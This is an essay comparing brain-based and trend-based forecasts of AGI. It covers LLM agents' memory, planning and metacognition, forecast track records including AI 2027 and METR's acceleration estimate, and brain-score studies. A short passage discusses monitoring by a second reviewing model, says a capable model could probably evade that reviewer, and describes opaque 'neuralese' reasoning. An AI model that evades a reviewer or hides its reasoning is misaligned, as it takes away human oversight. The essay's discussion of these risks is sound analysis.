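| Cortex: language and general knowledge | The pretrained network | Yes, in every LLM |
| Hippocampus: quick storage of particular events | Saved notes and searchable memory | Yes, though retrieval is imperfect |
| Replay from hippocampus to cortex | Further training on selected experience | Not in ordinary use, where the weights stay fixed |
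| Prefrontal cortex with basal ganglia: choosing the next thought and keeping to a goal | Trained chain of thought, plus plans and to-do lists | Chain of thought yes; planning aids still basic in mid-2026 |
| Conflict signals and the basal ganglia's "stop" pathway | Trained self-criticism, or a second model that reviews the work | In part |

### A week's research, one part at a time

Suppose a transport charity gives an AI a week to find out whether free bus travel raised passenger numbers in 40 towns. An LLM without tools would write an essay within minutes from its training data. If the charity lets it search the web and run calculations, it can do much better, but the records soon fill its context window and it loses older material. On Tuesday it finds that one town counts journeys while another counts tickets sold. By Thursday it has lost that detail, and it adds the two figures together.

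With a memory, the model saves a note about the two kinds of count in Tuesday's run and looks it up in Thursday's. But it can still drift from the project. On Wednesday, it might come across a dispute about bus-lane cameras and spend the day saving notes about that instead.

So the charity adds planning. The scaffold keeps a list of subgoals and puts the current one back into the prompt at intervals, as coding agents already do. The draft is complete by Friday and reports a 30 percent rise in passengers.

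Most of that rise comes from six towns that installed new ticket machines in the same month. An experienced analyst would suspect such a large effect and look for an explanation like this. A model trained to check its work might do the same, or a second copy of the model could review the draft. Without a check, memory makes the mistake worse, because the system saves "30 percent" as a finding and relies on it the following week.

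Herd argues that better memory and better executive function make each other more useful, and the example shows why. At the end of the week, though, the model still has the same weights as on Monday, plus a folder of notes about buses. Byrnes would say that it hasn't become a better analyst. Herd expects developers to add some form of continual learning, but he isn't sure that human-level AGI needs it.

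### Do LLMs lack the habit of checking?

Herd has come to think that metacognition explains much of why LLMs seem so clever but make such poor agents. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Herd (2026) argues that people overlook these skills because practice has made them automatic. Just as an expert skier can't list the separate movements in a turn, a careful thinker can't list habits such as recalling the open questions before changing the subject.

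He also suggests why LLMs would be slow to pick up these habits. Every sentence of the training text follows a grammar, so models learn grammar first. Reasoning appears only indirectly in finished prose, and decisions about how to manage it, such as when to give up on an approach, hardly appear at all.

Herd found only one direct comparison with people. Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning text of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more of their effort on metacognition, or managing their own thinking, than the models did. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when they needed to widen it, and they often repeated checks they had already made. The real gap may have been larger, because Herd says most metacognition is silent, so the recordings probably missed much of it. But these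 were open models from 2025 or earlier, and Herd was only guessing when he wrote in February 2026 that newer ones still had many of the same weaknesses.

Other work suggests that the models have useful information about their own errors but don't use it well. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of reasoning models, and the classifiers could predict whether an answer was correct. A separate program could use these predictions to stop the reasoning early without losing accuracy. Herd likens these signals to those that the anterior cingulate cortex, an area in the middle of the frontal lobes, produces when a person's possible responses conflict. The classifiers didn't transfer very well between topics, although human self-knowledge also varies with expertise.

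### Herd's predictions so far

In 2023, Herd forecast that systems like AutoGPT would improve quickly. These programs had an LLM set its own tasks, with a searchable memory and prompts that stood in for executive function. Herd now says they "did not quickly become useful" and calls his forecast largely wrong about speed and ordering. He was right that chain of thought would be a major step toward human-like ability, and memory and planning aids appeared in products about three years after he proposed them.

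Herd's view also implies a different pace from Byrnes's. If developers are filling in a known list of abilities, AI should approach human competence in stages, in products that people can watch improve. Progress need not be smooth, because a part that was useless by itself can become valuable once another part works. Herd thinks developers can probably build and align such agents up to roughly human levels of autonomy and competence, after which "it gets really dicey".

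Coding agents have improved in jumps. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) dates one to 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's testers reported that it could do tasks that had been nearly impossible for its predecessor a few weeks earlier, and Willison, a software developer, thinks the claim held up. Claude Code had already been available for nine months, so the jump came from a better model inside an existing scaffold. This counts against the 2023 idea that scaffolding would account for most of the progress. It fits better with Herd's current forecast, in which developers both scaffold the LLM and train it in the missing abilities.

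### Reasoning that people can read

Herd expects LLM agents to be easier to supervise than other kinds of AGI because they reason in English, which people and other models can read. He proposes an "internal independent review", in which a separate copy of a model examines each planned action before the agent takes it or saves it to memory. He considers the automatic modes in Claude Code and Codex a minimal version of this. A highly intelligent model could probably get around such a reviewer, so he sees it as one safeguard among several.

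He increasingly suspects that safety researchers should deliberately build human-like LLM agents, since other kinds of AGI wouldn't leave a record of their reasoning in English. He hasn't started building them himself, because too few people have examined the idea critically for him to rule out wishful thinking.

The prediction of legible reasoning has held in that reasoning models write out their steps in words, but those words don't always determine what the model does next. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with no answer or too little information, and reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer or asking for clarification. In several cases, the reasoning text contained doubts but the final answer was confident.

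Developers also have a reason to stop making models reason in words. A commenter under the metacognition post points out that a model could instead pass itself long lists of numbers, which AI researchers call "neuralese". These carry more information than a token and might let doubt build up gradually, so that the model changes course before making a mistake. Such a model could still have every function on Herd's list, but nobody could simply read its reasoning.

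### Designed parts or trained skills?

An LLM might develop the missing abilities without anyone designing a part for them. Another commenter on the post points out that reasoning models often write "wait" before reconsidering a step. Herd replies that the word seems to work like the "stop" mechanism in the basal ganglia, which learns to halt actions that will probably turn out badly. The models picked up the word from human text, and reinforcement learning presumably made them use it more often.

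This supports Herd's claim that complex thought needs some way of stopping to reconsider, but it is much weaker evidence that neuroscience helps people build one. A third commenter thinks early reasoning training mostly taught models when to use skills they already had, and that enough further training should improve the skills themselves. Herd agrees about the early training. He worries that this will limit how much such training can improve metacognition, but he allows that combining simple skills in the right order can amount to a new skill.

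The evidence he collects on design is mixed. Kargupta and colleagues also tried prompting models to use the kind of thinking that most helped on each sort of problem. This improved results substantially in some cases but worsened them almost as often, and it tended to hurt weaker models more. They didn't try it on DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in their study. Training worked better in a project called Double-Checker (Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a modest amount of practice in criticising solutions, then had them revise their answers repeatedly, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose a lot. This suggests that developers can teach models to criticise their own work, at least in mathematics.

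The cognitive scientist Ron Sun puts far more weight on design than Herd does. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs? Or Vice Versa?* (2024), he proposes fitting LLMs into a cognitive architecture such as Clarion, which he developed over decades to model human psychology. Clarion separates implicit processes, which are intuitive and hard to put into words, from explicit ones, which use rules and symbols. An LLM would handle much of the implicit processing, and symbolic methods would handle explicit reasoning. Other parts of the architecture would manage motives and monitor the system's own thinking. Sun thinks the older architectures also need an overhaul.

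Sun's design has the advantage that its explicit rules can be inspected and don't vary with the wording of a prompt. But reasoning models already do a great deal of explicit reasoning in ordinary text, without a separate symbolic system. Sun would have to show that dividing the work between a neural network and a symbolic system achieves something that further training of a single network does not. His paper is a proposal and doesn't present a working system that outperforms a reasoning model.

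If training supplies most of the missing abilities, Herd could be right about what AGI will be able to do even though his knowledge of the brain adds little to the forecast. People could have guessed that LLM agents needed better memory and planning by watching them lose track of long projects. Neuroscience might still help with details, such as which experiences to replay and how fast to learn from them.

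### Is the missing piece in the cortex or below it?

If Byrnes is right about the cortex, adding a database and a to-do list to an LLM would not solve the main problem. Herd, who modelled how the basal ganglia help people make decisions, thinks LLMs do much more of what the cortex does than Byrnes allows. He compares them to the cortex's language areas and says they hold more general knowledge than those areas do. On his account, much of what they still lack corresponds to the hippocampus and to the basal ganglia's control over thought. Both structures lie outside the six-layered cortex that interests Byrnes most.

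The case of Henry Molaison makes Herd's comparison plausible. In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and scored normally on intelligence tests, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events and could not have run a long project. Current LLMs resemble him in some ways. However, Molaison's cortex had been learning for 27 years before the operation. His case shows how much a trained cortex can do without a hippocampus, but not whether pretraining on text gives a machine anything as good as a trained cortex.

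Anatomy also doesn't neatly separate Byrnes's view from Herd's, because Byrnes's learning subsystem extends beyond the cortex and Herd's executive function depends on the prefrontal cortex as well as the basal ganglia. Herd says he pays little attention to how the brain's system for selecting actions keeps learning from the rewards of a person's own choices. LLMs lack this kind of learning, which is close to the centre of Byrnes's theory. A third possibility is that the important gap between LLMs and brains is in the reward signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

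Herd and Byrnes disagree about whether an LLM's pretraining is a good enough substitute for the way the cortex learns. If it is, agents with better memory and control should become able to manage projects that last months, and then years. If Byrnes is right, they should stall before that, however good their notes are. Today's agents are much more capable than the AutoGPT of 2023, which favours Herd so far, but they are still far from passing Byrnes's company test.

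For years Herd kept his theories of thought unpublished in case they helped someone build a brain-like AGI. In *My research agenda and work* he says they wouldn't have made a difference, because LLMs have surpassed the brain-like approaches. This is slightly at odds with his concession that Byrnes's kind of AI could still overtake LLMs.

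## The view that trends in AI predict better than the brain does

Byrnes and Herd both look to the brain to work out what LLMs lack, though they reach different conclusions. Other forecasters prefer to measure how fast AI systems are improving and extrapolate. Someone in 1900 predicting when people would fly would have learned more from the weight and power of petrol engines than from watching birds.

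### Wings and flapping

Aircraft can fly without flapping because different mechanisms can perform the same function, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability. Birds flap because muscles can pull on a bone but can't spin a propeller. Flapping is essential only for animals that power their flight with muscle, but a survey of nature would have made it look essential to all flight, because insects, pterosaurs and bats evolved flight separately and flap too.

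The brain has constraints of its own. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, it runs on about 20 watts, and the birth canal limits its size at birth. A brain also can't copy what it has learned into another brain, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning, whereas an AI company can train a model once and run huge numbers of copies. People may have evolved to learn from very little experience partly because their lives are short and they can't copy skills, so a machine without those limits might not need that ability.

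The neuroscientist David Marr gave a useful way to sort such comparisons in *Vision* (1982). He explained information-processing systems at three levels: the goal, the algorithm and the hardware. A cash register's goal is to add up prices. Its algorithm might be to add the digits column by column and carry the tens, and its hardware might be gears or a chip. Another machine could have the same goal but a different algorithm, or the same algorithm but different hardware.

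The existence-proof argument is that the brain shows general intelligence is possible. It is about the goal and holds whatever the mechanism. Byrnes's prediction is about the algorithm, since he expects the cortex's way of learning to run on ordinary computer chips. Ion channels and electrical spikes are hardware, and neither Byrnes nor Herd thinks AGI needs them.

To infer that AGI will use an algorithm because the brain does, one must also show that few other algorithms would work. Some problems do have few good solutions. Aeroplanes have wings, as birds do, and the Wright brothers learned from watching birds that twisting the wings helps control a turn. But aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and it is hard to know in advance which of the brain's features AGI will share. Comparing species doesn't help much, because every known brain is made of neurons and faces the same limits.

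LLMs now write, program and prove theorems without a hippocampus or a brainstem, so those abilities don't depend on the brain's particular machinery. LLMs don't yet run companies over several years, so they aren't evidence that this ability is also independent of that machinery.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" adds historical support to this argument. In 2019 Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their understanding of how people do a task into a program, which improved for a while and then got stuck. Meanwhile, computers became cheap enough for a cruder method to overtake it. The winning methods used search (trying out many possibilities) or learning, both of which keep improving with more compute.

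Chess researchers tried to give programs a master's sense of which moves deserve attention. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it relied largely on examining about 200 million positions a second, which is not how Kasparov played. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier.

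The lesson counts most against proposals like Ron Sun's, which build in a theory of how human thought divides into parts. It counts much less against Byrnes, because the algorithm he has in mind is itself a general learner with little built-in knowledge, and he expects it to gain far more ability from the same compute than an LLM does. Sutton's examples mostly compare general learning with handmade knowledge, so we can't use them to predict which of two general learners will do better.

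Sutton doesn't think his "bitter lesson" favours LLMs. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they depend too much on human text and that systems learning from their own experience will overtake them, which is close to Byrnes's view.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts based on trends come with dates and numbers, so anyone can check them. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the results:

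| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
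| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparent solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Not everything came earlier than forecast. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

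He gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2 percent to 4 and then reaches 64 percent two years later. Someone who sees the first step and expects another two points every six months will predict 12 percent. (The doubling has to stop eventually, since no score can pass 100.)

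These results are good evidence that LLM methods had much more room to improve than most people thought. They are weaker evidence that trends predict better than neuroscience, because Todd didn't score any brain-based forecasts of the same measures. Extending a trend also took judgement, since Todd had two trends to choose from and hedged between them.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had been progressing at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At that pace, AI would take over AI research somewhat later than 2027.

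Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

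Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

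They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure.

The update is only a partial success for trend forecasting. The forecasters correctly expected AI to accelerate AI research, but they were surprised by how much it did. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters hadn't settled on an explanation when they published the update.

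Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

Small differences in how the acceleration continues greatly change the predicted date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that people should expect AI sooner but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when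 it's only a possibility.

None of these forecasts depends on AGI being an LLM. Automated researchers might improve LLMs, or they might find Byrnes's algorithm. The forecasts are therefore more useful for guessing when AGI will come than how it will work.

### How long until the next paradigm?

Many sceptics say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, and asks how long new paradigms take to arrive. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024.

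He treats AI designs as a family tree and asks which ancestor AGI will share with today's LLMs. LeCun, for example, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs. In that case, AGI would need an advance about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. AGI might instead need an advance as big as deep learning itself, and the last one of that size came 16 years ago.

Alexander then uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has already lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. He applies it to the wait for a new advance. If the last one came $t$ years ago, the chance of another within $x$ years is

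$$P(\text{within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{x}{t+x}$$

For $t = 9$, the chance reaches 25 percent after three years, since $3/(9+3) = 1/4$, and 50 percent after nine. For $t = 16$, it reaches 25 percent after a little over five years and 50 percent after 16. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25 percent chance of that paradigm arriving within three to five years, which is about how long people who expect AGI from LLMs think it will take.

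But a sceptic can just as fairly point out that the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and the same chance of waiting more than 48 years for another like deep learning.

The derivation of the formula isn't specific to AI. It assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the fraction of the gap that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within $x$ years if that fraction is at least $t/(t+x)$, which has a probability of $1 - t/(t+x)$, or $x/(t+x)$.

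We can test the rule on the longest gap between his dated landmarks, the 43 years from 1967 to 2010. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 25 percent chance of another landmark by 1979 and a 50 percent chance by 1985. The next one on his list came in 2010. This doesn't refute the rule, which allowed a 21 percent chance of waiting at least that long. But if someone had recalculated the 25 percent window every year, with the window growing as $t$ grew, it would have included the next landmark only from about 1999, which means it would have been correct for exactly the last quarter of the gap. The same is true of a gap of any length, so the rule's good average record is built in and doesn't tell us where in the gap we are now.

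The result also depends heavily on the choice of landmarks. Alexander leaves out 1986, when backpropagation became popular as the way to train networks with several layers. If Byrnes's missing algorithm is a change on that scale, $t$ is 40 and the chance of finding it within 25 years is 38 percent. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably arrive within 25 years, which implies a higher chance than the rule gives. If chain of thought counts as a big enough advance, $t$ is instead 2 and the chance reaches 50 percent in 2028.

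Alexander's other reasons are stronger than the formula. Easy discoveries run out, but fields also gain researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to do research, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula predicts.

He also thinks it would take effect quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the computers. He expects them to keep scaling LLMs while that works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying out proposals they already have, and progress to continue from where LLMs left off.

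This requires one of those proposals to work, and Byrnes thinks nobody has found the right idea yet. Alexander's two expectations are also in tension. If a company can immediately give a new algorithm enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain, progress may jump, as Byrnes fears, rather than resume at the old rate.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Some people who expect AGI from LLMs also use the brain as evidence. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suspects that System 2 is just System 1 used in a slightly different way. The human brain is about three times as heavy as the chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated some six million years ago. The commenter thinks that was too little time for a new kind of intelligence to evolve, so the brain must mostly have grown larger. Unless chimpanzees already had a System 2, ours would then have emerged from a bigger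 System 1.

The commenter adds that humans have no extra lobe for deliberate thought. Such thought depends somewhat more on one region at the front of the brain, but the neurons there look much like neurons elsewhere. Brain tissue can also change function. In people blind from birth, for example, an area that would normally process sight may process sound.

On this view, chain of thought did for LLMs roughly what evolution did for apes. Developers let models write down their steps and rewarded the good ones, additions the commenter calls "kind of trivial hacks". The commenter wouldn't be surprised if fewer than ten such additions were enough for AGI, but would be surprised if AGI needed something other than deep learning.

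Genetics supports the first step of this argument. Sam, who writes the newsletter Apperceptive, learned from the neuroscientist Randy Buckner that fast evolutionary changes have to be genetically simple. Evolution can add neurons to an existing region fairly easily, but evolving a new kind of region is very hard.

Byrnes, however, starts from the same short stretch of evolution and concludes that humans have a simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack. Even if he and the commenter agreed that evolution mostly made the ape brain bigger, they would still disagree about whether an LLM works enough like an ape brain for making it bigger to succeed too. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle that. Elephants show that the design matters, since their brains are about three times as heavy as ours but have only about a third as many neurons in the cortex.

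Chimpanzees may also have some System 2 thinking. In a Swedish zoo, a male called Santino collected stones in the morning, while he was calm, and threw them at visitors hours later. If that was planning, deliberate thought predates the human brain, and evolution only had to extend it.

Culture also weakens the argument that a bigger brain was enough. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as big as ours but lived by hunting and gathering. Much of the difference between us and chimpanzees therefore comes from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. But LLMs learn much of that knowledge from their training text, so they may not need to accumulate it again.

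### Tasks that the curves leave out

The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project used it to forecast when AI would replace human programmers. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace programmers, and perhaps no finite length would be enough. Programmers also do work that doesn't divide into separate tasks with a clear end.

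They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A speedup of 1 means no help, so they track the speedup minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI today, they will work 2 times as fast after one doubling and 3 times as fast after the next. They also use revenue, which, like the speedup, comes from real work and is therefore harder to dismiss than test scores. But a company can earn a lot from AI that does most of a job and leaves the rest to people.

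Byrnes can therefore accept all of these trends and still predict that LLM progress will level off. Steady improvement on tasks LLMs can learn doesn't show whether they can learn everything, just as a steady rise in the speed of propeller aircraft couldn't show whether one would reach the moon.

A reader in another discussion on Astral Codex Ten thinks LLMs are systematically bad at "hyperpolation", which means extending a pattern into a new dimension instead of applying it to more cases of the same kind, and that this explains why they can't write a good joke. Someone else replies that Microsoft's Copilot, after reading how souls work in a story's invented society, pointed out that by this theory the heroine wasn't her parents' child. The same person had found every other LLM "dumb as a brick" at discussing the story, so the example leaves the question mostly open.

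Mathematics is a better test. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Here the trend in test scores did carry over to solving open problems, which the tests couldn't measure. Byrnes could still reply that mathematics is a special case because proofs are easy to check.

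Another reader on the blog complains that believers rarely compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions of the past, or explain why the same blind spots couldn't recur. One reply is that AI forecasters extrapolate from measured progress, so sceptics should explain why it would stop. That's fair, and Byrnes does offer an explanation. But the reader also has a point, because people choose what to measure, and mostly choose tasks that are short and easy to score.

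Neuroscience can still help people who forecast from trends, because a theory of how people think can suggest abilities that existing tests miss. Byrnes gives the example of someone who learns to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. Researchers could turn this into a test by giving successive AI models the same robot and the same few hours, then comparing their results.

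## Do language models work like the brain's language areas?

Herd compares LLMs to the cortex's language areas, whereas Byrnes thinks the cortex runs an algorithm unlike an LLM's. Neuroscientists can compare language models and brains fairly directly by testing whether activity inside a model predicts activity in the brain of someone reading or hearing the same words. It does, and around 2021 several teams took this as evidence that models and brains process language in similar ways. Other researchers have since found more mundane explanations for much of the match.

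### How researchers calculate a brain score

A volunteer reads or listens to a text while a machine records brain activity. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels. A scanner often takes about two seconds per image, so it can't follow single words. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, is much faster. Electrodes on the surface of the brain are also much faster, but only surgical patients have them. Many teams first locate each volunteer's language network by checking which areas respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

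They then run a language model on the same text and save the activity of one layer. They often use GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 1,600 numbers for every token. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers add up its tokens' vectors or use only the last token's vector.

A linear regression connects the two sets of data. For each voxel $v$, it finds the weighted sum of the model's numbers that comes closest to the voxel's responses:

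$$y_v = X\beta_v + \varepsilon_v$$

Here $y_v$ lists the voxel's response to each sentence, $X$ has one row of model activity per sentence, $\beta_v$ holds the weights, and $\varepsilon_v$ is the remaining error. The larger of the two most-used experiments had only 384 sentences. With 1,600 weights to adjust, a regression could fit 384 responses perfectly, including the noise. Researchers therefore usually penalise large weights, a method called ridge regression. They also fit the weights on some sentences and test them on the rest.

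The brain score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted responses $\hat{y}$ and the real responses $y$ to those held-out sentences, divided by a noise ceiling:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r(\hat{y},\, y)}{\text{noise ceiling}}$$

The ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach, given how noisy the recordings are. Researchers can estimate it by measuring how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. They repeat the calculation for every layer of the model, average over voxels and people, and usually report the best layer.

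A model can therefore score 100 percent while accounting for only a small share of the variation in brain responses. The ceiling for the 384-sentence recordings was 0.32, so a model with a perfect score has a correlation of 0.32 with those recordings. Squaring the correlation shows that the model accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

### The results that made people take notice

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with fMRI from people reading short passages, electrode recordings from people reading single sentences, and fMRI from people listening to stories. GPT2-XL scored close to 100 percent on the passages and the single sentences, but only 32 percent on the stories. Earlier kinds of model typically scored 30 to 50 percent at most.

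Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that evolution and learning have optimised the brain's language system for prediction too. More surprisingly, GPT2-XL scored about 51 percent with random weights, before any training, which suggested that the transformer design was somewhat brain-like. But each experiment included only five to nine people.

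In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used electrodes to look for prediction more directly. They found that brain activity before a word began carried information about that word, even after they removed what simple word pairings could explain. Vectors from GPT-2, which depend on the surrounding text, predicted activity at more electrodes than "static" vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. The static vectors still predicted activity at many electrodes.

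*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) was the largest of the early studies. Its 102 participants each read isolated Dutch sentences for an hour in an fMRI scanner and an hour in an MEG scanner. Caucheteux and King trained dozens of small transformers and compared them with the recordings at 100 stages of training. Models generally matched the brain better as they became more accurate at predicting words, and the correlation between accuracy and brain match was 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. But the most accurate models matched slightly less well. For models trained on next-word prediction, the fMRI match peaked at 32 percent accuracy, although the best models reached 46 percent.

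Caucheteux and King also give a reason to be careful with noise ceilings. In MEG, the model's correlation with the brain was 0.041, about twice the estimated ceiling of 0.020, so that ceiling can't be a true maximum.

### Turning the language network up and down

Most brain scores come from existing recordings. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner, and the team trained a regression to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network from GPT2-XL's activations. They then used the regression to predict responses to about 1.8 million other sentences, and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

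Three new participants read these sentences mixed in with the original thousand. The response to the "drive" sentences was 86 percent higher than to the ordinary ones, and the response to the "suppress" sentences was 98 percent lower. When four more people read the sentences grouped by type, the differences were smaller, at 13 percent higher and 57 percent lower.

One of the drive sentences was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one of the suppress sentences was "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues had people rate the sentences on ten properties and found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed the sentence was.

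This is the most convincing of the founding results because the match held for new people and new sentences, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the data. It means that GPT2-XL's activity contains information about what makes the language network respond strongly. But the team predicted only one number per sentence, the size of the response, and it is possible to predict that without knowing how the network processes language.

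### Much of the match comes from simple features

The first serious problem was how researchers had divided their data. Activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so each scan resembles the one before it. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the training set often contained neighbouring sentences from the same passage as a test sentence. A regression could then predict brain activity well from which passage a sentence belonged to, without any information about the passage's language.

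Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, checked this on the same three sets of recordings. They built a model with no linguistic content, which encoded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. On the randomly divided passage data, this model beat GPT2-XL. When the team kept whole passages together on one side of the divide, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

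They then asked how much of the remaining match simple features could explain. If $R^2$ is the share of variation that a set of features predicts in held-out data, the part of the LLM's success that simpler features also account for is

$$1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + LLM}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}}$$

Suppose an LLM alone predicts 4 percent of the variation, simple features predict 3 percent, and the two together predict 4.5 percent. The LLM then adds 1.5 points to what the simple features predict, so they account for the other 2.5 of its 4 points, or 62.5 percent of its success. In the two passage experiments, where GPT2-XL alone predicted between 3 and 4 percent of the variation, the results were:

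| Features, each row adding to the one above | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Which sense of a word applies (such as "mouse" the animal or the device) | 86% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The usual meanings of words, along with each sentence's length and position, accounted for most of GPT2-XL's success in predicting activity in these brains. The meaning of words in context, which transformers are known for capturing, added fairly little. In the single-sentence electrode data, a word's position alone accounted for 82 percent of GPT2-XL's success.

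Sentence length and position also explained almost all of untrained GPT2-XL's score. With random weights, an early step in the network tends to push its numbers slightly above zero, so their sum over a sentence grows with each word and reflects the sentence's length. The network also receives a vector marking each position, which indicates where in the passage the sentence comes. This removes most of the evidence from these recordings that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

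Two other studies used the same passage recordings and, Feghhi and colleagues note, the same random division. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reached the conclusion in its title, which agrees with the table above. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) reported that models match the brain even when trained on only about as much language as a child hears. This would matter for the debate about data, but somebody needs to repeat the study with whole passages kept together.

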